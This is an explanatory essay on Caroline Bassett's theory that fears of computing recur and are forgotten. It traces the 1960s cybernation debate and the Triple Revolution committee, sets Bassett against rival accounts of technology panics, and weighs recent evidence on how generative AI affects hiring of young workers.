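# Caroline Bassett on recurring automation anxiety and what it says about fears of AI

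## Bassett's claim that fears of computing return and are forgotten

Automation anxiety is public worry about machines replacing people or controlling them. People have felt it about factory robots, office mainframes, databases and, recently, artificial intelligence, and each time many have thought the danger unprecedented. In *Anti-computing* (2021), Caroline Bassett, professor of digital humanities at the University of Cambridge, argues that hostility to computers comes in irregular waves. In her account, each wave responds to some new machine but also reuses older objections, which few people notice because they have forgotten the last wave. If she is right, a fear of AI that repeats an earlier one may be a false alarm, or it may be a sound objection that nobody dealt with the first time.

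Bassett started out as a computing journalist, taught at the University of Sussex and moved to Cambridge in 2019, according to Academia Europaea's short biography, *Caroline Bassett*. The book began with an interview in New York with Alice Mary Hilton, a veteran of the American automation debates of the 1960s, shortly before Hilton died. It also owes a good deal to Ben Roberts, a Sussex colleague who wrote a narrower article about automation and work with Bassett, *Automation Now and Then* (2019).

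### What counts as anti-computing

"Anti-computing" is Bassett's own word for any form of dissent from computers, unease about them or refusal of them. Her examples include the British printers who fought electronic page make-up in the 1980s, people who objected to the data that a finance package called Lotus 1-2-3 might collect, holidaymakers on a "digital detox", and train passengers who prefer silence to electronic noise. She also uses the word for her method of reading the history of computing through the people who objected to it. She sorts the objections into eight overlapping forms but otherwise varies how broadly she uses the term.

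If anti-computing is loose enough to include both a print union's strike and a taste for quiet carriages, its recurrence is unsurprising. The interesting claim is the narrower one that particular objections come back and that the people who make them do not know they are repeating anyone.

Bassett argues throughout against what she calls the teleological account, in which computing advances inevitably and anything in its way is a temporary obstacle. On this view, a law, a technical bottleneck and a protest movement are all the same sort of obstacle. Hannah Arendt's quarrel with the automation enthusiasts of the 1960s and the dissent of Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who turned against his own field, become minor episodes. Bassett concedes that the campaigns failed if the measure of success is less computing, and that open hostility has been rare compared with general acceptance.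 It was occasionally more common. She told CRASSH, a humanities research centre at Cambridge, that an anti-computing league in England once had as many paid-up members as there were computers.

Bassett does not oppose computers. "I am not declaring for anti-computing," she writes, and she thinks kinds of computing other than those now dominant could be creative and serve justice. In Academia Europaea's *Gender, technology, and resistance*, an interview from September 2025, she said that she and her co-authors on another book were not "anti-computing in a global sense". They objected to waste, misdirection and a failure to weigh the drawbacks. She studies the losing side as a historian would, because she suspects the winners' account leaves out much of what happened.

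### Old objections in new forms

The argument's first premise is that similar objections recur, and evidence for this is easy to find. Britons worried about the growth of databases in the 1970s and the late 1990s, and they are worried again now. Bassett finds at least thirty years of fears about a data society behind the alarm over "big data". Edmund Berkeley, who edited *Computers and Automation*, one of the first computer magazines, lost his enthusiasm for the fully computerised society and renamed the magazine *Computers and People*. He was worried about dehumanisation, but people who now accuse AI of dehumanising its users rarely mention him.

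Her second premise is that every wave is both old and new, which she calls "discontinuous continuity". The machines, laws and politics differ each time, so the objection never returns in quite the same form. But it does return, because capitalism persists in remodelled forms and the machines still have a digital basis. She uses most of the theory in her opening chapters to explain how a wave can be both old and new.

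Bassett takes the idea of the topos from Erkki Huhtamo, who works in media archaeology, a field that often studies discarded devices and neglected histories. A topos is a ready-made cultural formula through which people make sense of one new technology after another. Bassett and Roberts apply the idea to automation anxiety, which they describe as new each time but always drawing on older material. One of their examples is a cartoon printed in the magazine *Punch* in June 1955, in which a giant robot with "Automation" written across its chest looms over a factory gate while a worker with a spanner cowers in a shed. The word "automation" was new, but cartoonists had been using the humanoid robot to stand for unemployment since the late 1920s.

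Bassett draws on Valerie Traub, a historian of sexuality, to explain why a stock picture catches on in one decade and falls out of use in the next. Traub studied ways of understanding the body that appear, disappear and return generations later, changed but recognisable. She calls this pattern "cycles of salience". Bassett admits that she is compressing the idea, since Traub covers very long periods of history and computing is only about seventy years old. She also says that the returns are irregular, and calls them "erratically predictable". The phrase is honest, but it weakens her claim, because a theory that expects some objection to return, at some time, in some altered form, would be very hard to disprove.

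The German critic and philosopher Walter Benjamin held that the past is unfinished, and that what the victors have settled may become unsettled. Following him, Bassett and Roberts call the automation debates "unfinished business". Unlike the ideas of Huhtamo and Traub, which can be used to describe a pattern neutrally, Benjamin's view allows one to say that the losers of an old argument may have been right.

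Recurrence alone cannot establish that, and others have read the same record the opposite way. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) reviews the alarms over writing, printing, the telephone and the internet and concludes that they should give alarmists pause. It argues that writing extended memory more than it weakened it, and that calculators raised the level of work mathematicians had to do. It also grants that past false alarms do not prove the next one false. The pattern settles little by itself, so one has to look at how particular fears ended.

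### Where the forgetting comes from

Bassett's third premise is her most original. She argues that waves of fear about computing are forgotten for reasons that lie in computing itself and in the markets that sell it. She links this forgetting to presentism, a wider habit of treating the present as self-contained, which makes its problems look new and its past irrelevant. Critics of computing share this habit with its promoters. She sees it in two reactions since 2010, the anger at social media platforms and the alarm over state use of personal data after Edward Snowden's disclosures. In both cases, critics presented their target as new. In a 2025 interview with Academia Europaea, she said that people who think their own technology changes the order of things lose interest in earlier injustices and end up "entirely trapped in the present". *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) argues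 that presenting AI as an unprecedented threat that calls for specialised expertise favours industry insiders over democratic deliberation.

Bassett begins her explanation of the forgetting with how computers work. A computer in Alan Turing's sense is universal, meaning that it can carry out any calculation for which someone can write the instructions. It has to clear away one program to run the next. Bassett sees this as a forgetfulness built into computing, and adds that even AI systems made of neural networks have difficulty with memory.

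The step from there to public memory is the weakest in her argument. Clearing a processor between programs has no evident effect on whether a print worker remembers a strike. Computers also keep archives that make old protests easier to find than they used to be. Bassett partly anticipates this objection when she remarks that storage is not the same as working memory, but her remark is about computers and doesn't explain why people forget. In the same chapter she criticises the German media theorist Wolfgang Ernst for putting the operations of hardware first and society second, and the same criticism seems to apply to her here. Perhaps she means only an analogy, in which case something else must explain the forgetting.

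Interfaces are a more plausible explanation for the forgetting. Designers consider an interface successful when users feel that they are touching the thing itself, so that they "write" on a screen without thinking about the code beneath. Computers also disappear into other objects. Bassett notes that people in 2020 readily saw a driverless car as a computer but did not see an ordinary car as one, though it was full of digital circuits. These points are true, but they explain why people fail to notice computing, which is not quite the same as forgetting an objection to it, since a driver who never knew the car contained a computer has no objection to forget.

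The link is much easier to see with upgrades. Manufacturers keep enough of the old version for customers to carry on using their skills, but they advertise the novelty without mentioning what they kept. Bassett's example is the tablet, a cross between a computer and a smartphone that its makers sold as a new category. An objection usually targets a particular product, so when that product leaves the shops, the objection seems out of date, whether or not anybody ever answered it.

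The largest cause she gives is compulsion. Ellen Meiksins Wood, a historian of capitalism, argued that markets became capitalist when taking part in them became compulsory, and Bassett applies this idea to computing. People can choose only among options the industry has set. The big firms buy up the innovators and close down open systems, and after a while the computing that exists looks like the only kind there could have been. Objections could easily fade under these conditions, because someone who cannot do without a thing has little use for reasons against it. But Bassett separates compulsion from determination. People can still balk at what they are compelled to do, and she reads each returning objection as a moment when the compulsion weakens.

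She calls the result an amnesia that is "partial but real, partly consented to". She argues for it by reasoning about devices and business practice, and cites no survey of what people remember. She comes closest to a count in a footnote on the word "Luddite", whose use in Google's corpus of printed books peaked around 2000. That suggests a process slightly different from forgetting, in which the public kept using the machine-breakers' name after losing track of their reasons.

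### Fears that someone answered and fears that people dropped

Bassett's small cases allow a rough test of this claim. When screens first came into offices, unions responded to fears for pregnant women by calling for iron aprons to be worn while word-processing. The worry died after screens changed. This looks like the clearest example of a fear that simply expired, but Bassett does not say whether anyone addressed it. The early screens may have been harmless, or manufacturers may have removed a real danger when they changed the design. Either could explain why the worry faded. A related complaint about eye strain has since returned as concern over blue light. Bassett also wonders whether the criticism of working relations behind such a demand goes out of date when the equipment does. She is right to raise this, because the question of who decides what equipment a pregnant typist must use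 remains after the screens change.

In the 1990s, professional photographers argued over whether Photoshop and digital images would destroy photography's claim to documentary truth. Defenders of "real" photography held that a picture was evidence because of its material connection with what had been in front of the camera. Nobody settled the argument, and digital photography took over anyway. Deepfakes, which are images and recordings that AI has fabricated or altered, have revived the doubt about whether a picture can serve as proof, although hardly anyone now bases the case on that material connection. Bassett's description fits this case well, because people stopped worrying about digital photography without resolving the doubt, and now have the same doubt about AI.

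Bassett and *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* draw different conclusions from the continuity between old and new problems. The paper treats the use of deepfakes for blackmail as a new form of an old problem, deliberate deception for the sake of coercion. It concludes that ethicists have nothing to puzzle over here, since everyone already knows that blackmail is wrong. Bassett thinks we should return to the old debate because it is unfinished. The two positions are compatible up to a point, because people can fully understand that something is wrong and still fail to prevent it.

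Bassett gives no history of automated passport gates, and only asks readers whether they were once against them and whether they remember when they stopped. The questions work because many readers will have no answer. Habit could explain that without any theory of computing. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* describes "privacy panic cycles" over technologies from the first portable cameras to drones, which ended as societies adapted to each one. *What I didn’t grow up with is dangerous* similarly reports that personal experience with a new technology weakens the belief that it corrupts the young. Familiarity is a simpler explanation than any of Bassett's, but it only explains how a fear ends. It doesn't show that the fear was mistaken, because people can get used to things that are bad for them.

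Bassett's best example is Britain's Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, which governs surveillance by public bodies. Parliament passed it despite wide opposition from campaigners and the liberal, radical and mainstream press. Britain has since introduced what many regard as an extension of the act, and by Bassett's account there was much less public debate the second time. Obsolete equipment cannot explain the decline in debate, and she records no rebuttal that satisfied the critics. But her account does not rule out that the public weighed security against privacy and changed its mind.

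It is doubtful how far these cases generalise, because Bassett selected them. She doesn't claim to be complete, deliberately avoids "the most obvious cases", and describes her work as deciding which fragments to pick up and which to leave on the ground. For a chapter on bodies and machines, she chose Hannu Rajaniemi's science fiction over the British campaign to censor computer games in the 1990s because the fiction was more intriguing. This is a reasonable way to write cultural history, and it can show that some fears were dropped without an answer, but not what proportion were. Estimating that would also require the dull cases, including fears that went away for good because they were wrong.

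### Radio, comics and a rival explanation

A more awkward difficulty is that people forgot technology panics long before computers could have contributed to the forgetting. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) begins with Mary Preston, an American paediatrician who studied hundreds of children aged 6 to 16 and concluded in 1941 that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. Preston compared the way some of them consumed these dramas to an alcoholic's drinking. Americans owned 6,000 radios in 1922 and 44 million by 1940. The fear has since practically disappeared, and Orben suspects that many parents today would be delighted to find their children listening to radio plays.

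That happened without any program clearing its predecessor from memory. Even the sense of compulsion was already there, as when a parenting magazine of the period complained that "we are powerless to shut it out". Some people remembered the earlier fears and noticed the pattern, but this did not stop it. In 1935 Gruenberg, the director of the Child Study Association of America, listed the cinema, the car, the telephone, the sensational newspaper, the comic strip and the cheap paperback as earlier invaders of the home that had frightened parents.

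Orben explains the repetition by the incentives of politicians and scientists. When a technology spreads, the public begins to worry, partly because people believe that technology drives society and cannot be steered. (In a 1998 study that Orben cites, 53 per cent of policymakers agreed that technology is an autonomous force nobody can stop, which matches Bassett's teleological account.) Politicians then take up the worry, since championing children carries little risk. Senator Estes Kefauver, for example, made a name in 1954 by leading an investigation into Superman comics. Politicians ask scientists for answers, but the scientists have no general theory to start from, so they first ask whether the technology harms all children. They then ask which children and which content, and later whether troubled children seek the technology out. Before the work can guide policy, a newer technology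 arrives, money and attention move to it, and the same questions start again.

Orben's account strongly supports Bassett on one point, that fears can fade without being answered. Orben reviews radio, comic books, television, video games and social media and finds that evidence did not calm the public in any of these cases; society "simply moves on". Campaigners against comics even got the legislation they wanted, but adolescent aggression remained a problem. The pattern therefore seems to be common rather than an artefact of Bassett's choice of cases. But Orben's cycle does not depend on anything specific to computers. If this account is right, upgrades and compulsory technology may speed up or deepen the forgetting, but they cannot have started it.

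Orben's explanation is limited because it is about children and their leisure, where a politician gains by siding with the worried. In the surveillance case, the worried were attacking the government's own bill. They were worn down by a system they could not leave, not by a shortage of psychological theory. Bassett means this kind of situation when she writes of compulsion. Fears of automation at work have more in common with the surveillance case than with fears of radio, since parents could at least try to switch the radio off.

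## The cybernation scare of the 1960s

Bassett bases her argument mainly on an American fear in the early 1960s that computers were about to end paid work. Delmar Harder, a vice-president of Ford, had coined the word "automation" in 1947 for the devices that passed a part from one machine to the next. Within ten years people were also using it for the automatic control of a whole plant and for office computing. Bassett and Roberts quote a 1956 British government report that listed all three meanings and called automation "a new word for what is both old and new".

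Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who helped found cybernetics, gave the worry about jobs its usual form in his 1948 book *Cybernetics*, though he did not use the word "cybernation". Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Its main idea is feedback. A machine that measures the results of its actions can correct itself, so nobody has to supervise it. Wiener thought that the first industrial revolution had devalued the human arm and that the second would devalue the brain. He expected that skilled scientists and administrators would still find work, but that the average person would have nothing to sell that was worth buying.

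John Diebold, whose 1952 book did much to popularise "automation", took the idea of a second industrial revolution from Wiener but left out his pessimism. He regarded Ford's transfer devices as ordinary mechanisation and took as his model the oil refinery, where instruments monitored and adjusted one continuous process. He admitted that automatic control went back at least to a flour mill of 1784, and he doubted that automation would cause mass unemployment. In 1955 he was the first witness at a congressional committee's hearings on automation (Bassett and Roberts give 1956, the year of the committee's report). Jobs were plentiful, which made it easy to be calm. Wright Patman, the chairman, boasted that no witness had opposed automation. Union leaders asked only that someone manage the change for the workers' benefit, and the committee assumed that Americans could choose between more leisure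 and more goods.

There was also very little automation to be afraid of. Even in mid-1961, the United States had only 5,371 computers, 40 per cent of them military, according to a count Bassett and Roberts take from the historian Thomas Rid.

### What Michael and the Triple Revolution committee predicted

Donald Michael, a political scientist writing for a think tank in Santa Barbara, California, turned these scattered worries into a forecast in his pamphlet *Cybernation: The Silent Conquest* (1962). He coined the word "cybernation" to avoid repeating "automation and computers". Robert Theobald later explained in *Cybernation and Human Rights* (1968) why the combination mattered. An automated line could turn a block of metal into an engine without human help, but it was too inflexible to put many people out of work until it was combined with a computer.

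Michael's best evidence concerned jobs that employers no longer needed to fill. In 1960 the Census Bureau used 50 statisticians for tabulations that had required 4,100 in 1950. The Bell telephone system handled 50 per cent more calls than ten years earlier with only 10 per cent more staff. Michael argued that firms would more often stop hiring than fire existing workers, so the harm would appear late and in scattered places, and the machines would already be running by the time anyone traced it to cybernation. He expected Black workers to suffer disproportionately, since they had found their steadiest employment in the docks, factories and mines that were already automating. He expected middle managers to follow as computers took over routine decisions. He doubted the usual remedies, arguing that retraining was useless without a job at the end of it and that shorter hours helped only where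 the old work still existed to be shared.

Michael also predicted that the transition would sort Americans into four "leisure classes": the unemployed, the badly paid on short hours, the well paid on short hours, and professionals as overworked as ever. He thought the real leisure problem would be in the second class, who would have free time but neither the money nor the habits to enjoy it. He rejected a moratorium on cybernation because both science and competition with other countries depended on it. He thought some control was necessary, but he didn't expect Congress to create an agency with enough power before the crisis arrived.

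The pamphlet made the front page of the *New York Times*, and Edmund Berkeley's firm, Berkeley Enterprises (1962), printed the text for the computer trade. In *Cybernation*, a reviewer for the left-wing magazine *Dissent* wrote that the real question would soon be whether industrial workers had any hours of work at all. Paul Mattick (1962), a Marxist critic, was more skeptical and pointed out that Michael had assumed the trends of the past ten years would largely continue for another twenty.

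Bassett suspects that few outside specialist and political circles followed the debate. Alice Mary Hilton, the programmer and activist whom Bassett later interviewed, complained in 1964 that cybernation was affecting millions who had never heard the new words for it. But people could fear cybernation without knowing those words. In *Discussing cybernetics and future and interviewing Dr. Alice Mary Hilton*, the broadcaster Studs Terkel played Hilton a recording of a 15-year-old girl from Chicago's inner city who expected hardly any work in her future because "our machines are taking over".

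In March 1964, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution sent President Lyndon Johnson a policy based on a forecast much like Michael's. The three revolutions were cybernation, nuclear weapons that had made war unwinnable, and the worldwide demand for human rights. The 35 signatories included Hilton, the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and James Boggs, a Black car worker from Detroit. Michael did not sign. (Bassett gives the number as 32, following a later article, and Bassett and Roberts sometimes call the group the "Triple Alliance".)

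The committee's economic argument was that a society which distributes income through jobs would stall once machines did most of the producing. Displaced workers would live on minimal benefits and be unable to buy what the machines could make, so factories would run below capacity and more people would lose their jobs. As evidence, the committee cited growth in output per hour of more than 3.5 per cent a year since 1961 and official unemployment that had stayed at or above 5.5 per cent throughout the decade. It estimated that over eight million people wanted work, twice the official count.

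None of this proved that computers were to blame. The committee acknowledged that most economists attributed the same figures to a shortage of demand, which a government could remedy by familiar means. Congress had been relaxed about automation in 1955, when jobs were easy to find, so the fear seems to have tracked unemployment at least as closely as the spread of the machines.

The committee mainly proposed an adequate income for every individual and family as a right, whether or not they worked. For the transition, it wanted government licensing to regulate the speed of cybernation and, each year, an extra 100,000 teachers trained, up to a million low-cost homes built and at least $2 billion spent on public works. Boggs and Theobald dissented in a footnote. They thought the transitional programme suited the old economy of scarcity better than the coming one of abundance, because machines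 would take any new conventional jobs as well. A White House lawyer replied in April without mentioning the guaranteed income. He thanked the committee, listed Johnson's anti-poverty measures and told it about a proposed commission on technological change.

### Who would benefit, and when

In June 1964 Hilton gathered many of the people in this debate at a New York hotel for the First Annual Conference on the Cybercultural Revolution. In *The first time as argument*, Bassett interprets the conference as a dispute over who would benefit from cybernation and when. That seems right, because few of the speakers she quotes doubted that it was coming. Even Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close military ties, who called himself cautious, expected all production to be cybernated, though he thought men would have work for at least two more decades.

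Boggs wanted full cybernation and an end to wage labour. Unions had let Black workers in late and grudgingly, so he expected those workers to lose their jobs first and was unimpressed by speeches about the dignity of labour. He rejected the belief that people "must labor and be punished in order to be permitted to exist". He also feared violence during the changeover, as did James Houghton of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, who warned of Black and white workers fighting over disappearing jobs. Boggs concluded that the changeover should be quick. Hilton agreed, partly because she hoped it would be finished before a nuclear war could start.

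Victor Perlo, who was close to the Communist Party, rejected outright the idea that work would end. He blamed unemployment on capitalism and argued that people's wants would grow along with the capacity to satisfy them. He thought a planned economy could employ people as programmers, astronauts and development workers, and that in the meantime the government should build schools, hospitals and roads. He accused the others of "taking refuge" in the distant future. W. H. Ferry, a signatory of the Triple Revolution statement, told him to update his nineteenth-century thinking.

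Boggs and Perlo were both on the left and wanted to help the people who fared worst in the economy, but they disagreed about what a job was worth to those people. Perlo saw work as the source of labour's power, while Boggs was speaking for workers who had seldom had much of that power.

Betty Friedan, whose book *The Feminine Mystique* had appeared the year before, told the conference that half the population was already living in the cybercultural era. She meant middle-class housewives, whose machines had left them with time that they had not asked for, and she wanted women to share in whatever cybernation brought. She also remarked that most of those who thought about the subject were men. Michael's pamphlet rather bears her out: in it he called the prospect of unemployed fathers minding children while their wives worked "corrosive". (Hilton told Bassett in 2010 that she did not remember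 Friedan attending, but the proceedings record her contribution.)

The political philosopher Hannah Arendt took cybernation for granted. She said that she would consider the average American citizen, and refused to discuss any particular group. She argued that people freed from work might find nothing to do, whereas other speakers had promised that they would turn to art, science and literature.

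Her reasoning drew on *The Human Condition* (1958), where she had divided active life into three parts. Labour keeps the body alive, work makes lasting things, and action is what people do together in public, above all in politics. She thought modern society had already reduced most work to labour and left little room for action, and that cybernation would now take away the labour as well. She told the conference that people adapt to new conditions because the world they deal with shapes them, as it had shaped her own generation between the horse-drawn carriage and the credit card. But "vacant time is nothingness," she said. It gives people nothing to deal with, so she feared that even a species as adaptable as ours could not adapt to it.

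In *Crisis in Culture*, Arendt distinguished leisure, which she did not object to, from the vacant time that people fill with entertainment. Her model was the Greek citizen, whose political duties took up so much time that he was never idle. But she doubted that most people could live like that, and noted that even privileged classes had found complete freedom hard to handle. Hilton observed drily that it always seemed to be somebody else who couldn't handle leisure.

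Bassett admires the argument but criticises Arendt for having so little to say to Boggs or Friedan. The omission also weakened Arendt's case, because people whom employers had shut out of work and women with too little to do at home were the best evidence then available about life without a job. Friedan's housewives would have supported her argument, since they were not flourishing. But Boggs thought that exclusion had prepared Black Americans for a cybernated society better than most people, and Arendt gave no reason to think he was wrong.

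### Sceptics, and how the scare ended

The strongest replies came from people who doubted the forecast itself. George Terborgh, writing in 1965 for a manufacturers' association, argued that cybernation was one more technical change and would cause only limited, temporary disruption. According to Bassett and Roberts, his main point was that the alarmists had left out consumption. For example, if output per hour grows by 3.5 per cent a year, it doubles in about twenty years. A country then needs half the hours of work if it keeps buying the same amount, but as many hours as before if it buys twice as much.

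Terborgh's employers had an interest in this conclusion, but that doesn't make it wrong, and Perlo, the Communist sympathiser, had told the conference much the same about growing wants. The committee answered that people without wages cannot buy more, however much they want. The two sides therefore disagreed about whether displaced workers would find new jobs soon enough to keep spending, and neither could settle that in advance.

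The sociologist Daniel Bell attacked Michael's pamphlet in the *New York Review of Books* in 1965. Using a Labor Department study, he argued that Michael had exaggerated how far computers would spread and that the assumptions about productivity did not make sense. Michael replied in the same magazine, and the exchange was bad-tempered. The libertarian Yale Brozen mocked the alarmists' timing. Wiener had predicted "a decade or more of ruin and despair" in 1949, and Brozen complained that when this did not happen, the Triple Revolution committee simply predicted it for a later date.

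The sceptics were right about the next few years. Work did not end, and the word "cybernation" fell out of use. Martin Ford, a recent writer on automation, wonders whether the committee was merely early. Bell also supplied the idea that replaced cybernation. In *The Coming of Post-Industrial Society* (1973) he described an economy organised around theoretical knowledge, in which people would still work, but in different jobs. The historian Howard Brick thinks Bell wrote the book more or less in response to Michael. Bell's work made the "information society" the usual way to discuss computers and social change, and people stopped discussing the end of work.

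In a 1983 article on which Bassett relies, James Block attributed the silence to "entrenched interests" that preferred to keep market inequalities and blame workers. He also blamed the American left, which had historical ties to the working poor and had failed to face the uncertainties that cybernation raised. In his view the country had "deferred for a generation" its discussion of automation, of a society without work and of other ways to distribute income. Block may well be right about the interests, but he needs to rule out a simpler explanation. Once mass unemployment had failed to appear, a plan for living with it would have looked pointless even to people with nothing to gain from inequality.

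Bassett and Roberts conclude that debates about automation can run ahead of the technology, as this one plainly did. The scare only partly supports Bassett's claim that people drop such fears without answering them. The prediction that jobs would soon vanish proved wrong, but the committee's question about what, other than a job, should entitle a person to a share of the country's wealth remained unanswered. That question never depended on the forecast, because Black unemployment in 1964 was already more than twice the white rate.

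## Fears about jobs and the claim that this time is different

Work did not end after the 1960s, and people draw opposite lessons from that about AI. Some argue that today's alarm about mass unemployment will probably prove false because it resembles earlier alarms that did. Others agree that the earlier alarms were false, but think they came too early and that machines have become good enough to end work since 1964.

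### Why the earlier alarms failed

The first argument can serve as policy advice. In *Recurrent memes and technological fallacies*, Heatley and Howell (2024) complain that people now accept forecasts about the future of work as fact, although the forecasts are easy to test, so the burden of proof has shifted to the doubters. They want governments to adjust policy only once there is reliable evidence that the labour market is changing, and in which direction.

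Earlier alarms about automation were wrong about the total number of jobs, but workers were harmed in other ways. In *Automation Anxiety*, a lecture on fears of machines since the Luddites, Susskind (2025) concludes that the main worry, that there would not be enough work, was wrong time and again, but that the protesters also had legitimate grievances. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Learning From Automation Anxiety of the Past* gives the example of New York's lamplighters, who went on strike on 24 April 1907 and left Manhattan's 25,000 gaslights unlit. Almost the only places still lit that evening were a few roads in Central Park that already had electric lamps. The lamplighters were right to fear for their own jobs, even though a count of all jobs in New York would make their fear look like a false alarm.

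Today's alarm plausibly resembles the old ones, but the resemblance proves less than it seems to. Bassett and Roberts think that the imagery of automation recurs fairly independently of the machines. If they are right, cartoonists would draw a giant robot at the factory gate whether the real machine was weak or powerful, and similar fears are poor evidence that the technologies are similar.

The economic historians Joel Mokyr, Chris Vickers and Nicolas Ziebarth gave a better reason for calm in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (2015). They argued that the machines of the early nineteenth century could replace only a limited number of human activities and raised demand for people to do the rest. They thought permanent mass unemployment was very unlikely this time too, though they expected the transition to hurt some workers. They added that it is much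 easier to list the jobs a machine threatens than to imagine jobs that do not exist yet. In their account, the moral worry during the Industrial Revolution was that work was dehumanising, while people now are more likely to fear, as Arendt did, what losing work would do to them.

This explanation strengthens the first argument but makes it depend on there being other work that people can do and machines cannot. Earlier alarms proved false because there was always such work. James Boggs and Robert Theobald denied in 1964 that there would be, writing that machines would take any new conventional jobs as well. If they turn out to be right about AI, it will not matter how many earlier alarms were false.

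### Ford's argument

In *Rise of the Robots* (2015), the entrepreneur and futurist Martin Ford argues that alarm about automation is now justified. Ford asks whether the Triple Revolution committee was wrong or simply raised the alarm "far too soon", and concludes that it was too soon. According to Bassett and Roberts, his reasoning depends on two changes since then. Computers were in their infancy in the 1960s and had hardly affected the workplace. The economy was also different. The 1950s and 1960s were mostly decades of rising incomes and low unemployment, whereas recent decades have brought stagnant wages, recoveries without new jobs, a smaller share of income for labour and much more inequality. Ford thinks automation is behind many of these troubles.

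Ford's claim about the technology looks stronger now than it did in 2015. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) cite surveys showing that nearly half of American workers had taken up generative AI by 2025. They also note that AI's score on a software engineering benchmark rose from 4.4 per cent in 2023 to 71.7 per cent in 2024. Bassett and Roberts cite the economist David Autor, who doubted in 2014 that the computers then in prospect could do very much of what people do, but his doubt seems much less convincing now.

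The economic claim is weaker, because wages can stagnate and jobs can become scarce for other reasons. Employment growth roughly equals output growth minus growth in output per worker. If output grows by 3 per cent a year and output per worker by 2 per cent, employment grows by about 1 per cent. If output growth then falls to 1 per cent, employment shrinks by about 1 per cent a year, even though machines are improving no faster than before.

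The economic historian Aaron Benanav thinks something like this has happened. He argues that since the 1970s, countries have built more manufacturing capacity than the world's markets could absorb. Industrial growth slowed, and no other sector grew fast enough to make up for it. He expects this to lead to insecure and badly paid work more than to unemployment. He also thinks talk of automation keeps coming back because the economy repeatedly fails to provide enough decent jobs and people blame the newest machines.

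Benanav's explanation fits the 1950s and 1960s well, since Congress was calm about automation while jobs were plentiful. It fits the latest fears less well, because they grew after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when American employers were still adding jobs. An impressive new product seems to have been enough to cause them.

Productivity figures also give little support to Ford's argument. According to Particle.news' *AI Is Remaking Work, Not Erasing It*, the economist Jason Furman finds that growth in American output per hour has accelerated to about 2.8 per cent since 2023. That is still slower than when the Triple Revolution committee thought it was facing an emergency, when the rate was above 3.5 per cent.

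### Correctionism

Bassett and Roberts object to Ford's treatment of the past, which they call correctionism, but do not dispute his technology or his economics. In their view, Ford assumes that people with primitive computers must also have had a primitive understanding of computers, so that someone writing today can correct their views. His account then leaves out the disagreements of the 1960s and the question of who had the power to make one side's argument prevail, and keeps only the claim that the technology is better now. They make the same complaint about Aaron Bastani, who hopes the automation Ford fears will bring a communist utopia.

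This is a fair criticism of Ford's history. Victor Perlo and George Terborgh both objected that people would want more as machines produced more. That objection did not depend on how good computers were, so improvements in computers do not refute it.

But the criticism does not refute Ford's forecast, because he could misunderstand 1964 and still be right about the 2030s. Better technology may also be the difference that matters, and if so, it is reasonable to cite it.

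They reject the first argument as well. They don't treat the old debates as a "prescient foretelling" of the present or as evidence that such scares never come true. They don't judge whether Ford has more reason for alarm than the committee had, because they are more interested in why such alarm recurs. They think it naive to assume that the outcome depends in any simple way on the technology and economic effects that can be measured now. Their later chapter in a 2023 handbook of critical AI studies, edited by the sociologist Simon Lindgren, covers the same subject. Its title refers to the "apparently odd recurrence" of debates about computation, AI and labour.

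### Whether to prepare

Historians can leave the forecasts alone, but a student choosing a career or a minister planning unemployment insurance has to decide whether to act on them. A record of false alarms gives such people less guidance than one might expect. Suppose there have been five alarms about mass unemployment, all false. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating the chance of something that has not happened yet, adds one to the number of true alarms and two to the number of all alarms, then divides the first by the second. This gives a one in seven chance that the sixth alarm is true. On that estimate, preparing is worthwhile if the harm it would prevent is more than seven times as great as the burden of preparing.

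The figure is only an illustration, because nobody agrees on how to count the alarms and the formula assumes that the sixth is like the others, which Ford denies. Still, someone who believes every earlier alarm was false can reasonably prepare for this one.

The history is more useful for showing where to look for early effects on jobs. If Donald Michael was right that employers would stop hiring before they fired anyone, a government that follows Heatley and Howell's advice may wait too long, especially if it watches for layoffs.

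Bassett recommends studying the past mainly as a source of questions. In the interview *Automation Anxiety*, she says that people are "dazzled by the new" and often ignore questions of discrimination and equality until it is too late. The question she and Roberts take from the 1960s, who benefits and when, is worth asking even if the forecasts are wrong. But a minister also needs evidence about employment to decide how much money to set aside.

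### Employment since ChatGPT

The most discussed evidence of a change comes from ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million American workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed a fixed set of ADP's client firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. The researchers used GPT-4 to estimate each occupation's "exposure", meaning how far a language model could take over its tasks, and sorted occupations into five groups by this estimate. They then compared employment across the groups within each age band.

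They found no general loss of jobs. Employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, and even in the most exposed group it rose by about 4 per cent. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs is now 19 per cent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the other groups, up from a 15 per cent shortfall in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

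The shortfall arose as Michael expected, because employers are hiring fewer young workers into exposed jobs. Young workers already in those jobs have not been leaving or losing them at a higher rate than before.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used records of what people ask Anthropic's model Claude to do, distinguishing tasks people hand over from tasks they work on with its help. Young workers' employment has fallen in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over, but in those where they mostly use Claude as an aid, it has held steady or grown, and workers over 40 have done slightly better. This pattern is the best reason to think that AI is involved, because it is hard to see why high interest rates or remote work would produce it.

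Rising interest rates are the most popular rival explanation, since they began to climb in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied to critics in February with *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. They accepted that rates affect overall employment but did not think rates explained why entry-level hiring had suffered most. Their August figures support this view. The occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. When the economists allow for that sensitivity, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers stays at about 18 percentage points.

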